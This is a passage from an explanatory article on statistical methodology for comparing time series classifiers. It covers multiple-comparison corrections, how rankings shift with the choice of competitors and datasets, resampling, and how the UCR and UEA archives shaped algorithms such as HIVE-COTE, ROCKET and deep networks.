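Testing many pairs produces false alarms, so a correction is necessary. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equivalent, about two pairs would be expected to differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Holm's correction keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. With n pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/n, the next smallest below 0.05/(n − 1), and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value that fails and declares that pair and all the remaining ones not significant. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and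 Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) gives results for five classifiers on 108 UCR datasets that illustrate Holm's correction. ROCKET and MultiROCKET use random convolutional kernels, while InceptionTime, H-InceptionTime and ResNet are neural networks. Of the ten pairs these classifiers form, the four that include ResNet have p-values of 0.0001 or less, well below their thresholds. The table shows the other six pairs and the threshold for each.

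| Pair | Wins / ties / losses | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET v. InceptionTime | 65 / 9 / 34 | 0.0008 | 0.0083 |
| MultiROCKET v. ROCKET | 63 / 10 / 35 | 0.0023 | 0.0100 |
| MultiROCKET v. H-InceptionTime | 60 / 12 / 36 | 0.0149 | 0.0125 |
| H-InceptionTime v. InceptionTime | 51 / 21 / 36 | 0.0489 | 0.0167 |
| ROCKET v. InceptionTime | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 | 0.0250 |
| ROCKET v. H-InceptionTime | 51 / 8 / 49 | 0.7452 | 0.0500 |

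The procedure stops at MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime, because 0.0149 is above 0.0125. That pair and the three below it are therefore not significant.

A critical difference diagram marks each algorithm's mean rank on a single line. A bar joins the algorithms in each clique, a group in which the tests found no significant difference. The win, tie and loss counts imply mean ranks of 2.37 for MultiROCKET, 2.86 for H-InceptionTime, 2.88 for ROCKET, 3.09 for InceptionTime and 3.81 for ResNet. One bar joins MultiROCKET to H-InceptionTime, and another joins H-InceptionTime, ROCKET and InceptionTime.

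H-InceptionTime is in two cliques, even though MultiROCKET is significantly better than the other two members of the lower one. This isn't a contradiction, because algorithms in the same clique aren't necessarily equally good. Demšar called it "statistical nonsense" to conclude that an algorithm belongs to two groups that differ. He said the correct conclusion is that there isn't enough data to tell which group it belongs to. Sharing a clique is weak evidence that two algorithms are equally good. For example, ROCKET and InceptionTime share one, but when Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues applied a Bayesian test to the same 108 datasets, they found a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better by a meaningful margin and a 17.3% probability that the two are practically equivalent.

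### How a third algorithm changes the order

The Wilcoxon test removed one way for other algorithms to affect the comparison of two, but the critical difference diagram still orders algorithms by mean rank. Suppose A beats B on three of five datasets and loses on the other two, so A's mean rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Then add C, which comes last on the three datasets A won and between B and A on the other two. A's mean rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B is now ranked ahead of A even though their own results haven't changed.

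| Datasets | A, without C | B, without C | A, with C | B, with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

B now ranks ahead of A, although neither algorithm's accuracy has changed on any dataset. Each loss to B used to lower A's rank by one place and now lowers it by two, because C also beats A on those datasets.

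The same thing happened among the five classifiers above. ROCKET beat H-InceptionTime on 51 datasets and lost on 49, so it would rank first if they were the only two. With the other three included, H-InceptionTime moves ahead because it lost slightly less often to MultiROCKET and ResNet. These two are nearly tied, so neither order means much, but the effect isn't limited to near ties. When Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues replaced ResNet with a different weak classifier in another comparison, the interval-based method DrCIF overtook InceptionTime, and the difference between them became significant.

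In a scenario from Benavoli and colleagues, a researcher exploits this by comparing a new algorithm with both an existing one and several inferior versions of the new one. Suppose there are three inferior versions, and the new and existing algorithms each win half the datasets. When the new algorithm wins, its variants also beat the existing one, which comes fifth. When the existing algorithm wins, the new one comes second. The new algorithm's mean rank is therefore 1.5 and the existing one's is 3, although they are tied head to head. A researcher could do this innocently, since papers often include reduced versions of a method to show what each part contributes.

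Holm's correction also makes the significance of a difference between two classifiers depend on which others are compared, because its thresholds depend on the number of pairs and their p-values. Removing ROCKET from the five-classifier comparison leaves six pairs. The threshold then rises from 0.0125 to 0.025 for MultiROCKET against H-InceptionTime, and from 0.0167 to 0.05 for H-InceptionTime against InceptionTime. Both differences become significant and every clique disappears, although the results of the four remaining classifiers are the same.

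To search for such changes systematically, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four leading classifiers and added every possible set of four others from a pool of 19, making 3,876 comparisons. They found four different patterns of significance among the original four, and the most common appeared in fewer than half of the comparisons. They also pointed out a perverse incentive, since a researcher who wants to say that a new algorithm is "not significantly worse" than the leader can get that result by adding more competitors.

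### The multiple comparison matrix

The proposed remedy is the multiple comparison matrix, a grid with algorithms listed along both sides in order of mean accuracy. Each cell compares two algorithms, giving the mean difference in accuracy, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value without any correction for multiple tests. For MultiROCKET against ROCKET, for example, the difference is 0.0119, the record is 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and the p-value is 0.0023. None of these figures depends on the other algorithms in the matrix, so two papers that use the same scores on the same datasets will always report the same figures for a given pair.

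The drawback of this stability is that, without a correction, a large matrix will contain some significant results that are due to chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this partly because they think an honest correction is impossible, since it would have to count every variant of an algorithm that the researchers tried and discarded, as well as those in the final table. They also argue that corrections reduce false alarms but miss more real differences, and see no reason why a field should always prefer that trade-off. They kept the p-value in the matrix mainly because they expected many researchers to find removing it too drastic.

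Demšar's objections also apply to ordering by mean accuracy. For example, Middlehurst and colleagues collected published results for six multivariate classifiers on 25 UEA datasets. HIVE-COTE 2.0 (HC2), an ensemble of several kinds of classifier, has a mean accuracy of 74.0%, against 71.4% for ConvTran, a neural network. HC2 beats ConvTran on 12 datasets, loses on 11 and ties on two, but ConvTran has the better mean rank, 2.62 against 2.82. About two thirds of HC2's lead in mean accuracy comes from a single dataset, EthanolConcentration, where it scores 77.2% and ConvTran 36.1%. That result would matter a lot to someone who needs to measure alcohol in sealed bottles, but it might not to someone choosing a general-purpose classifier. The difference between the two classifiers is not significant under the Wilcoxon test, so the data don't support either order with confidence.

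The matrix is also harder to read than a diagram, because five algorithms need ten pairwise comparisons and 20 need 190, although researchers can choose to show only the rows for a new algorithm. Its mean accuracies, win counts and p-values all depend on which datasets are used.

### Choosing the datasets

To show how badly a selective choice of datasets can mislead, Dau and colleagues invented a distance measure called FQT. They wrote a mock paper excerpt comparing FQT with Euclidean distance on 20 UCR datasets, using the archive's own splits and the same nearest-neighbour classifier for both. FQT had the lower error on all 20, with reductions ranging from 0.8 percentage points on Strawberry to 6.8 on CBF, where the error fell from 14.8% to 8.0%. In the excerpt, they also noted, correctly, that FQT is a mathematical metric and therefore easier to index than DTW.

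FQT, or "First Quarter Truncation", discards the first 25% of every series and computes the Euclidean distance on the rest. The numbers in the excerpt were real, but the curators had chosen the 20 datasets because FQT did well on them. Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, where a win meant reducing the error by at least one percentage point. Strawberry just misses that threshold. The losses were generally larger than the wins, and on MedicalImages the error rose by 23 points.

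A significance test doesn't protect against this. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all 20 independently chosen datasets about twice in a million trials. A reader who knew only the 20 results would therefore have strong statistical evidence that FQT was better. But the p-value is valid only if the researcher didn't choose the datasets by their results, and readers can't confirm this from the published table.

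Dau and colleagues concede that reviewers would probably see through an idea as crude as FQT, but they think many complicated algorithms also do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most. They quote papers that tested on 11, 22 or 48 UCR datasets without explaining the choice, and say they can't tell whether the authors picked favourable ones. Between about 2006 and 2011, the maintainers gave access to the archive only to researchers who informally pledged to test on all of it. Some still used a subset, and the maintainers suspect that a few left out the citation to avoid drawing attention to this. Testing on a subset can be reasonable if the selection criterion is public and unrelated to accuracy. For instance, one team with a slow algorithm used 17 datasets because they were small.

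Dau and colleagues argue that a method suited to certain domains, as some authors describe theirs when results are mixed, is useful only if one can tell in advance which domains those are. They recommend plotting, for each dataset, the gain predicted from the training data against the actual gain on the test data. On the BeetleFly dataset, DTW removed most of the training errors but slightly raised the test error, so this dataset would count against DTW on such a plot.

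Selective testing is common on the UEA archive too. Middlehurst and colleagues surveyed 155 peer-reviewed papers that proposed new multivariate classifiers and used the archive's 30 original datasets to support them. They warn that they probably missed some papers and that their figures are estimates.

| Year | Papers | Average number of datasets | Average number of algorithms | Papers with code |
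|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 28.5 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 8 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 2021 | 12 | 19.2 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 2022 | 18 | 19.0 | 7.9 | 15 |
| 2023 | 15 | 17.3 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 2024 | 39 | 21.4 | 10.3 | 19 |
| 2025 | 54 | 19.2 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 2026 (early) | 6 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 2 |

The average paper used about 19 of the 30 datasets, and there are almost 55 million ways to choose 19 from 30. Authors can have reasons other than poor results for leaving datasets out. Four of the datasets have series of unequal length, which many algorithms can't handle, and papers on large pretrained models often use the same fixed set of ten. But readers usually can't rule out that authors chose datasets that favoured their method. Only 73 of the 155 papers (47%) clearly provided code that would let someone run the missing datasets, and in 2025 the share was 37%.

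Twenty-five of the papers compared more algorithms than datasets. Studies with so few datasets have little power to detect differences between algorithms. With ten algorithms on 19 datasets, roughly the average for 2025, two algorithms' mean ranks would have to differ by at least 3.1 for the difference to be significant under the Nemenyi test. On the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, they would have to differ by at least 1.2.

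### How far rankings move when datasets change

Deliberate selection is the worst case, but the choice of datasets also affects rankings when nobody is trying to influence them. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the SuperGLUE scores of about 55 language models to recompute the ranking for every possible selection of four of its eight language tasks. The 70 selections produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long sequences, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks they list separately. They concluded that an algorithm's reputation depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tasks a field has adopted.

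A newer study of time series classification is more reassuring about the ranking as a whole. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) used published results for 35 classifiers on 112 datasets to measure how well small subsets of the datasets reproduced the full ranking. It compared rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best selection method chose datasets by properties of the series, without using the classifiers' scores, and reached 0.95 with only five datasets. Random subsets did almost as well, averaging about 0.92 over sizes from two to 20.

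A correlation of 0.95 mostly reflects agreement about which classifiers are strong and which are weak. With 35 classifiers, it would still be 0.95 if the order of the top ten were reversed and the other 25 stayed in place. Papers that introduce a new algorithm usually claim that it ranks near the top, so the result does little to justify testing on only five datasets. It is much better support for using a small subset to discard poor ideas early.

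Even when subsets rank methods well on average, a particular subset can rank them badly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that random subsets of agent tasks gave respectable correlations on average, but the worst case on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, was −0.19, which means the order was slightly reversed. For time series, Gusev and Zaytsev found that a typical selection method needed five datasets to reach a correlation of 0.90 on average, but 11 to reach it reliably.

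### Resampling

Even with every dataset included, each score depends partly on the luck of a single train/test split, so large comparisons use resampling. According to *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (Henderson and Fulcher, 2026), the main univariate bake offs scored each algorithm on 30 splits of every dataset and averaged the results. The first is the archive's own split, and the other 29 are random but keep the same proportion of each class. Dau and colleagues add that the training and test sets should keep their original sizes, and that every algorithm must get the same 30 splits.

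Averaging over splits removes much of the luck in which cases fall in the test set, but not the luck in which cases the donor collected. All 30 resamples of BeetleFly, for example, reuse the same 40 series. Demšar stressed that the sample size in his tests is the number of datasets, and that resampling only makes each dataset's score more reliable. Treating 30 resamples of 14 datasets as 420 independent results would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because resamples of the same dataset have overlapping training sets.

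Shuffling cases between the training and test sets can defeat the purpose of a split, as with the gesture recordings split by person. Bagnall's group built a dataset for detecting fraudulent alcohol from measurements of bottled spirits, and kept all the measurements of each bottle in the same set so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognising bottles.

Few papers on new multivariate algorithms report resampling. Middlehurst and colleagues found that 26 of the 155 papers reported it and nine used some form of cross-validation. Another 17 averaged over several runs on the same split with different random seeds, which reduces the effect of randomness in the algorithm but not the effect of the particular split.

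With repeated splits, researchers can also judge how large the difference between two methods is on each dataset. Henderson and Fulcher used them to compare nine sets of summary features on 124 univariate datasets, and 85.3% of their pairwise comparisons were ties. Mean ranks would still have put the nine in order, because ranking counts even a negligible difference as a full place. Henderson and Fulcher argue that this imposes a false hierarchy on methods that perform about equally well.

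### Datasets as independent draws

The Friedman, Wilcoxon and sign tests all treat the datasets as independent draws from a wider population of problems. This assumption matters most when datasets resemble one another. If one algorithm wins on all five of five unrelated datasets, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. If the archive holds two nearly identical versions of each dataset, the same algorithm wins ten out of ten and the p-value falls to 0.002, with hardly any new evidence. FQT's 20 wins included five datasets of finger-bone outlines, three of them of the same type of bone.

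Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues doubt that the results are a random sample from any population, because researchers develop algorithms and choose settings on the same archive they later use for testing. They suggest reading a p-value as describing how consistently one algorithm beat another on these datasets, not as predicting results on new ones.

More datasets would not solve this, and with enough of them, almost any real difference becomes statistically significant, even an advantage of 0.01 percentage points that no user would notice. Papers that report a significant result on a large archive should therefore also report the size of the difference.

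Related datasets are easier to deal with, because researchers can average scores within each domain first and then across domains, as Dehghani and colleagues describe for image benchmarks. The finger-bone datasets would then count once instead of five times. But someone has to define the domains, and an author who does so after seeing the results can still influence which method ranks first.

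## How the UCR and UEA archives steered algorithm design

In 2002, the year the UCR archive opened, Keogh and Shruti Kasetty argued that most reported improvements in time series research were too small to matter. They reimplemented the methods of more than two dozen papers and tested them on 50 varied real-world datasets. Switching datasets, or changing a minor detail that a paper had left out, could alter the results by far more than the reported improvement. This helps explain why one paper found wavelets better than the Fourier transform for representing series, another found the reverse, and a third found no difference.

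Keogh and Kasetty warned of two kinds of bias. Data bias is the choice, deliberate or not, of test data that confirms the result a researcher wants, such as the 20 datasets on which FQT did well. Implementation bias is a difference in how carefully researchers program their own method and its rivals. *The great time series classification bake off* (Bagnall, Lines and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from Ge and Smyth, who compared series by Euclidean distance without z-normalising them (subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation). Euclidean distance then did about as well as guessing on a task where it might have been perfect. A careful reader could spot the mistake in their figures, but probably not in a table of scores.

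The UCR archive's large shared collection made it harder to pick favourable data, and its published baseline scores let researchers check that they had programmed the baseline correctly. The archive also influenced what people built. Researchers tried to beat its baseline scores, used its datasets to decide which parts of an algorithm to keep or drop, and needed results on it for their algorithms to be included in later comparisons.

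### The baseline to beat

With 1-NN DTW as the score to beat, most data mining research on time series classification kept the nearest-neighbour classifier and changed only the distance, as Bagnall and Lines noted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Nearest Neighbour Time Series Classification* (2014). For example, Górecki and Łuczak combined DTW on the original series with DTW on a′ and b′, the differences between successive values:

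d(a, b) = α·DTW(a, b) + (1 − α)·DTW(a′, b′)

One group learned the parameter α from the training set and tested its new distance on 20 UCR datasets. Another group adjusted DTW for differences in the complexity of the two series and tested on 43 datasets. A third distance, which added a cosine transform, was tested on 47. All three papers claimed to beat DTW. In an extended version of *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) thought 20 datasets were too few to settle the first claim but found that the published results supported the other two.

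A 2008 comparison of eight distance measures on 38 datasets found none significantly better than DTW, and a later study of three newer measures on 72 datasets found the same. Combining distances worked better. The Elastic Ensemble takes a weighted vote of 11 nearest-neighbour classifiers, each with a different distance. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2024) reports that its mean accuracy on 112 UCR datasets was 0.811, against 0.756 for 1-NN DTW.

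A baseline can also be too easy to beat. Most authors reported a 17.9% error for 1-NN DTW on the Coffee dataset, and most new algorithms did better. But the archive's copy of Coffee was not normalised, and Bagnall and colleagues found that 1-NN DTW makes no errors once the data is normalised. Dau and colleagues add that an hour spent smoothing the data, tuning the warping window more carefully or using several neighbours instead of one can improve the baseline on at least several datasets. They consider beating DTW on some datasets necessary but not sufficient for introducing a new method.

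### The 2017 bake off

The first bake off on the enlarged archive appeared online in late 2016 and in print in 2017. Bagnall and colleagues programmed 18 recent algorithms in a common Java framework and ran them on 100 resamples of each of the 85 UCR datasets. Their two benchmarks were 1-NN DTW and Rotation Forest, an ensemble of decision trees that treats a series as an ordinary table row and ignores the order of its values. Rotation Forest trains each tree on a different rotation of the data, in which the attributes are combinations of the original ones.

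Only nine of the 18 algorithms were significantly more accurate than both benchmarks. All 18 had been published in prominent journals or conferences with supporting results on UCR data, so such publication was weak evidence that an algorithm improved on simple alternatives. An ensemble called COTE came first by a wide margin, and its average accuracy was over 8% higher than that of either benchmark. Some of the researchers who ran the bake off had invented COTE, and they feared that people would question the study because of it. They had also added 40 of the 85 datasets to the archive. They released their code and results so that others could check them, but the study was not an independent test of COTE.

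An algorithm qualified for the bake off only if its inventors had already tested it on at least some UCR data and made their source code available. Middlehurst and colleagues kept these conditions in 2024 and also required a reason for any missing datasets. They note that every approach they considered had relied on all or part of the archive for support.

Such conditions favour algorithms that suit the archive's format. The 2017 study left out generative models, which describe how each series might have arisen and compare those descriptions. Bagnall and colleagues explained that researchers usually proposed these models for other tasks, that code was often unavailable, and that in their informal opinion many were uncompetitive on most UCR datasets. They thought the models were better suited to long series of unequal length. But the study assumed that all series in a dataset had the same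 length, so handling unequal lengths could not improve an algorithm's ranking.

### From COTE to HIVE-COTE 2.0

COTE, now also called Flat-COTE, combines 35 classifiers that work on four representations of the data, as Lines, Taylor and Bagnall describe in *Time Series Classification with HIVE-COTE*. Eleven classifiers, the members of the Elastic Ensemble, compare the series directly. Eight use the power spectrum, which measures the strength of each frequency, and eight use autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself. The last eight use shapelets, short stretches of training series that help tell classes apart wherever in a series they occur. Each classifier votes with a weight equal to its cross-validation accuracy on the training data.

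*HIVE-COTE* (Lines, Taylor and Bagnall, 2016) built on COTE, the bake off's winner. In COTE, a representation with more classifiers has more votes. HIVE-COTE instead groups classifiers into modules, and each module gives one set of class probabilities. HIVE-COTE multiplies these by the fourth power of the module's estimated accuracy, so a module estimated at 82% has about four times the weight of one at 58%. The table follows an example from Middlehurst and colleagues for a single test case.

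| Module | Estimated accuracy | Weight | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.452 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.121 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.113 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

HIVE-COTE predicts class 2. With equal weights it would have predicted class 1, because modules C and D strongly favour it.

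The first HIVE-COTE had five modules, and its designers revised them over the next five years. Version 1.0 (HC1) dropped the slow Elastic Ensemble after finding that accuracy didn't suffer. It also stopped searching every possible shapelet and sampled 10,000 by default, which did not significantly reduce accuracy on the UCR datasets. HIVE-COTE 2.0 (HC2), released in 2021, has four modules:

- STC measures how closely each series matches a selection of shapelets and passes these distances to a Rotation Forest.
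- TDE slides a window along the series, turns each window into a short "word" that describes its main frequencies, and compares series by how often each word occurs.
- DrCIF grows decision trees on summary statistics, such as the mean and slope, from random intervals of the series. It also takes intervals from the differences between successive values and from the frequency spectrum.
- Arsenal is an ensemble of ROCKET classifiers, which use random patterns.

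The next table gives the mean accuracy of each module alone, and of the complete ensembles, on the 112 UCR datasets. Middlehurst and colleagues reran the algorithms in 2024, so these aren't the exact figures the designers had when they chose the modules.

| Type of feature | HC1 module | HC2 module |
|---|---|---|
| Shapelets | STC, 0.864 | STC, 0.864 |
| Word counts | cBOSS, 0.833 | TDE, 0.861 |
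| Intervals | TSF, 0.802 | DrCIF, 0.864 |
| Frequencies | RISE, 0.806 | DrCIF, 0.864 |
| Random patterns | None | Arsenal, 0.866 |
| Complete ensemble | 0.879 | 0.891 |

The replacements for the weaker modules were about three to six percentage points more accurate, but the ensemble gained only 1.2 points. HC1 was probably already compensating for its weak modules by giving more weight to the others. The four HC2 modules have almost the same mean accuracy, and combining them gives 2.5 points more than the best one alone. This is good evidence that they make different mistakes, since combining four classifiers that failed on the same cases would gain nothing.

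The archive also influenced the components of these modules. Catch22 is a set of 22 summary features that researchers selected from more than 7,700. They removed features that they couldn't calculate on most UCR datasets, kept those that predicted UCR classes well, grouped similar ones and chose one from each group. DrCIF uses Catch22, and HC2 uses DrCIF. UCR results therefore influenced the features, the module and the ensemble. Middlehurst and colleagues acknowledge that HIVE-COTE's developers judged all its advances on these datasets, which carries a risk of overfitting to the archive.

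### ROCKET and the demand for speed

COTE was accurate but very slow. The 2017 bake off stated that a faster algorithm with no significant loss of accuracy "would be a genuine advance in the field". Angus Dempster and colleagues published ROCKET in 2020, and Middlehurst and colleagues judge that it and its successors met this test.

ROCKET uses random convolutional kernels, which are short lists of weights that slide along the series. At each position, ROCKET multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, the kernel −1, 0, 1 fits in three positions on the series 0, 1, 3, 2, 2 and gives 3, 1 and −1, so it responds most strongly where the series rises. ROCKET keeps two numbers from each kernel, the maximum response (3 here) and the proportion of responses that are positive (two thirds).

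By default, ROCKET generates 10,000 kernels of length 7, 9 or 11 with random weights and adds a random constant to each kernel's responses. Some kernels are dilated, meaning that they have gaps between their weights, so a kernel with nine weights can cover a long stretch of the series. The resulting 20,000 features go to a ridge classifier, a linear classifier with a penalty on large coefficients. Training is fast because ROCKET learns only how much weight to give each feature, whereas an ordinary convolutional neural network also learns its kernels.

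MiniROCKET removed most of ROCKET's randomness by fixing the kernel length at nine and allowing only two weight values. It also kept only the proportion of positive responses. These changes made it more than ten times faster, with no significant difference in accuracy. MultiROCKET added three summaries of the responses, such as the longest run of positive ones, and applied the kernels to the differences between successive values in the series as well.

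Hydra counts patterns using random kernels, arranged by default in 64 groups of eight. At each time point, it selects the kernel in each group with the strongest response and counts how often each kernel is selected. MR-Hydra, short for MultiROCKET-Hydra, joins these counts to MultiROCKET's features and trains one linear classifier on all of them. On the 112 datasets, mean accuracy rose from 0.868 for ROCKET to 0.881 for MultiROCKET and 0.884 for MR-Hydra.

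The next table compares five classifiers from the 2024 study. Accuracies are means over the 112 UCR datasets, and training times are totals for 142 datasets, those 112 plus 30 that the study added. Proximity Forest is an ensemble of trees that uses the same distances as the Elastic Ensemble, and QUANT summarises the distribution of values in fixed intervals.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy | Total training time (hours) |
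|---|---|---|
| HC2 | 0.891 | 263.89 |
| MR-Hydra | 0.884 | 1.33 |
| QUANT | 0.867 | 0.22 |
| Proximity Forest | 0.837 | 743.42 |
| 1-NN DTW | 0.756 | not reported |

MR-Hydra trained about 200 times faster than HC2 and was 0.7 percentage points less accurate. The accuracy difference is significant on the 112 datasets but less apparent on the 30 new ones. One dataset accounted for a quarter of HC2's total training time. The median training time was about 15 minutes for HC2 and eight seconds for MR-Hydra, so most users of small datasets could use either. Middlehurst and colleagues attribute part of the speed gap to HC2's implementation, since one of its modules lacks an optimisation.

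HC2 has a mean error rate of 10.9%, compared with 24.4% for 1-NN DTW. But accuracy, the archive's own measure, leaves out some differences that matter to users. MR-Hydra's linear classifier gives only a class label, whereas HC2 also gives probabilities, which a doctor might need when deciding which patients to examine first. HC2 also ranks cases better, with a mean AUC of 0.968, against 0.913 for MR-Hydra. Designers who compete on accuracy alone have little reason to provide probabilities or improve ranking.

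### Why a method scores well

When an algorithm makes fewer mistakes on the archive, its inventors usually also explain why. Dau and colleagues suspect that many of these explanations are wrong, and they tested one on the CBF dataset.

Several papers had reported that wavelets improve classification. They attributed the gains to the wavelet transform's multi-resolution view of a series, from its overall level down to fine detail. When Dau and colleagues replaced the raw CBF series with the first 32 coefficients of the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, the error of 1-NN with Euclidean distance fell from 0.148 to 0.05.

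They then tried piecewise aggregate approximation (PAA), which divides a series into equal segments and replaces each one with its average. PAA works at only one scale. With 32 segments, its error rate was also 0.05.

The two results had to be the same. Whenever the original and reduced lengths are both powers of two, the shortened Haar and PAA representations contain the same information and give the same distances between series, up to a constant factor, so the nearest neighbour is always the same. For example, PAA with two segments reduces the series 2, 4, 6, 8 to 3 and 7. The first two Haar coefficients, apart from a scaling factor, are the overall average, 5, and half the difference between the two segment averages, 2. The PAA values can be recovered from these as 5 − 2 and 5 + 2.

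Dau and colleagues also smoothed the raw series with a moving average, which gave an error rate of 0.055. Applying the Haar transform or PAA to the smoothed series gave 0.057, so neither improved on smoothing alone. CBF consists of artificial series made from simple shapes with random noise, and averaging neighbouring points removes much of the noise.

This rules out the multi-resolution explanation for Haar wavelets on CBF, because a method that isn't multi-resolution gives identical predictions. It doesn't show how many other papers made the same mistake, but Dau and colleagues cite one research group that retested its own earlier wavelet method and found no significant advantage over simple smoothing. Like Langley, Dau and colleagues want researchers to remove the property they credit for a method's success and check whether the results get worse, which is now called an ablation test.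 Researchers can also add the property to an unrelated method and see whether that method improves.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of the same algorithm. The mean accuracy of WEASEL, another classifier that counts words, rose from 0.845 in version 1.0 to 0.874 in version 2.0. Middlehurst and colleagues credit dilation with the improvement, but version 2.0 also changed the word length, the number of symbols and the way it selects frequencies, and added features from the differences between successive values. Comparing the two scores can't separate the effect of dilation from those of the other changes.

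Middlehurst and colleagues also compared the average ranks of classifiers that use dilation with those of classifiers that don't, and found a significant difference. They warn that the data don't meet the test's assumptions. Several of the classifiers with dilation also borrow other ideas from ROCKET, so even a valid test of this kind couldn't show that dilation caused the difference.

### Deep and pretrained classifiers

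After the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, deep learning transformed computer vision, and many researchers expected it to do the same for time series classification. A 2023 survey of deep learning for time series classification cited 246 papers. The results on the UCR archive were less dramatic. A standard convolutional network had a mean accuracy of 0.727 on the 112 datasets, lower than that of 1-NN DTW. ResNet, a deeper network with shortcuts between layers, reached 0.833. InceptionTime, an ensemble of five networks with filters of several lengths, reached 0.874, about the same as MiniROCKET.

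In 2024, Middlehurst and colleagues wrote that they had seen no newer deep classifier that could realistically claim to beat InceptionTime or its extension, H-InceptionTime. However, they tested only five deep classifiers, and most of the recent ones had results only on multivariate data, which their study didn't cover. They also complained that researchers often compared their networks only with other deep classifiers, set up as weak opponents, and sometimes chose the final model by its test accuracy. The first practice is an example of what Keogh and Kasetty called implementation bias.

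Deep classifiers now dominate new work on the UEA archive. For the Multiverse relaunch, Middlehurst and colleagues surveyed papers that proposed multivariate classifiers and sorted them by type. Half of the 12 papers from 2021 used classical methods, such as shapelets or engineered features, compared with seven of 54 in 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 16 proposed transformers, networks that learn which parts of a series to relate to one another, and 12 proposed foundation models, a category that includes pretrained networks and general-purpose designs for several time series tasks. These ideas came largely from research on language and images, but the archive influences which versions researchers regard as successful.

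This growth has not produced clear evidence of better general-purpose classifiers. ConvTran, a transformer, nearly ties with HC2. TimesNet, a general-purpose network that the survey classes as a foundation model, has a mean accuracy of 68.5% on the same 25 UEA datasets, 5.5 points below HC2. But on the eight datasets of brain and heart signals, TimesNet scored higher than HC2 on seven and tied on the other. Two of these datasets have only 15 test cases, and on some of the others both classifiers did little better than guessing, so the pattern could be partly luck. If the pattern is real, a designer who looked only at the average would discard a method that suits medical recordings better than HC2 does.

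## Whether rankings changed when more datasets were added

If an archive's leading algorithms are better in general, they should still lead after its maintainers add datasets. Both time series archives have grown, but researchers usually introduced new algorithms or test procedures along with the new data, so few comparisons isolate the effect of the added datasets.

### What counts as a changed ranking

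Suppose algorithm A ranks significantly ahead of algorithm B, and the archive then grows. If B now ranks ahead of A, the order has reversed. If A is still ahead but the difference is no longer significant, it is unclear which of the two is better. If a new algorithm C outranks both, there is a new winner, but A may be as far ahead of B as before.

Most changes at the top of the UCR rankings have come from new algorithms. COTE won the 2017 bake off on 85 datasets, and HC2 won the 2024 one on 112. HC2 didn't exist in 2017, so comparing the two winners can't show whether the extra datasets changed any algorithm's rank.

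Even when two comparisons include the same pair of algorithms, the added datasets may not explain a different result. A batch of new datasets is usually much smaller than the archive, so a test on the new batch alone is less likely to detect a real difference. The new datasets may also come from different domains.

Researchers often change the protocol when they add datasets. Lines and Bagnall found no significant difference between DTW and three newer distances on 72 datasets, using one train/test split for each. Bagnall and colleagues later retested the distances on 85 datasets with 100 resamples, so any change in the results could have come from the added datasets or from the resampling.

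An algorithm's mean rank also depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. In the 2024 bake off, H-InceptionTime had a better mean rank than RDST, a classifier based on randomly chosen shapelets, although RDST won more of their head-to-head comparisons on the same 112 datasets.

### The UCR releases of 45, 85 and 128 datasets

A direct test would run the same algorithms under the same protocol on each UCR release, but no such comparison seems to have been published for the releases of 45, 85 and 128 datasets. Large comparisons also often leave out part of the latest release. *HIVE-COTE 2.0* (2021), for example, uses 112 of the 128 datasets. It excludes those with missing values or series of unequal length, so that an algorithm's handling of such data doesn't affect the results.

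*ROCKET* (2019) reports the nearest thing to a direct test. The method's settings, such as the kernel lengths, were chosen using 40 datasets picked at random from the 85, and the other 45 were held back. Across all 85 datasets, ROCKET ranked slightly ahead of HIVE-COTE, InceptionTime and TS-CHIEF, which is an ensemble of trees that combines several kinds of feature. On the 45 held-back datasets, TS-CHIEF ranked ahead of ROCKET. Neither difference was significant, so this reversal could easily be chance. The developers of the rival methods had also been free to use the 45 datasets, which may have given those methods an advantage.

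ROCKET's designers also tested it on the 43 datasets that were added to the archive in 2018. Nobody had yet published results for the leading algorithms on these datasets, so they could compare it only with 1-NN DTW. ROCKET was more accurate on all but four. Some of its advantage may come from how series of unequal length were handled. The archive's maintainers had padded these series with random noise before running DTW, whereas ROCKET's designers used cross-validation to choose between rescaling them and leaving them unchanged.

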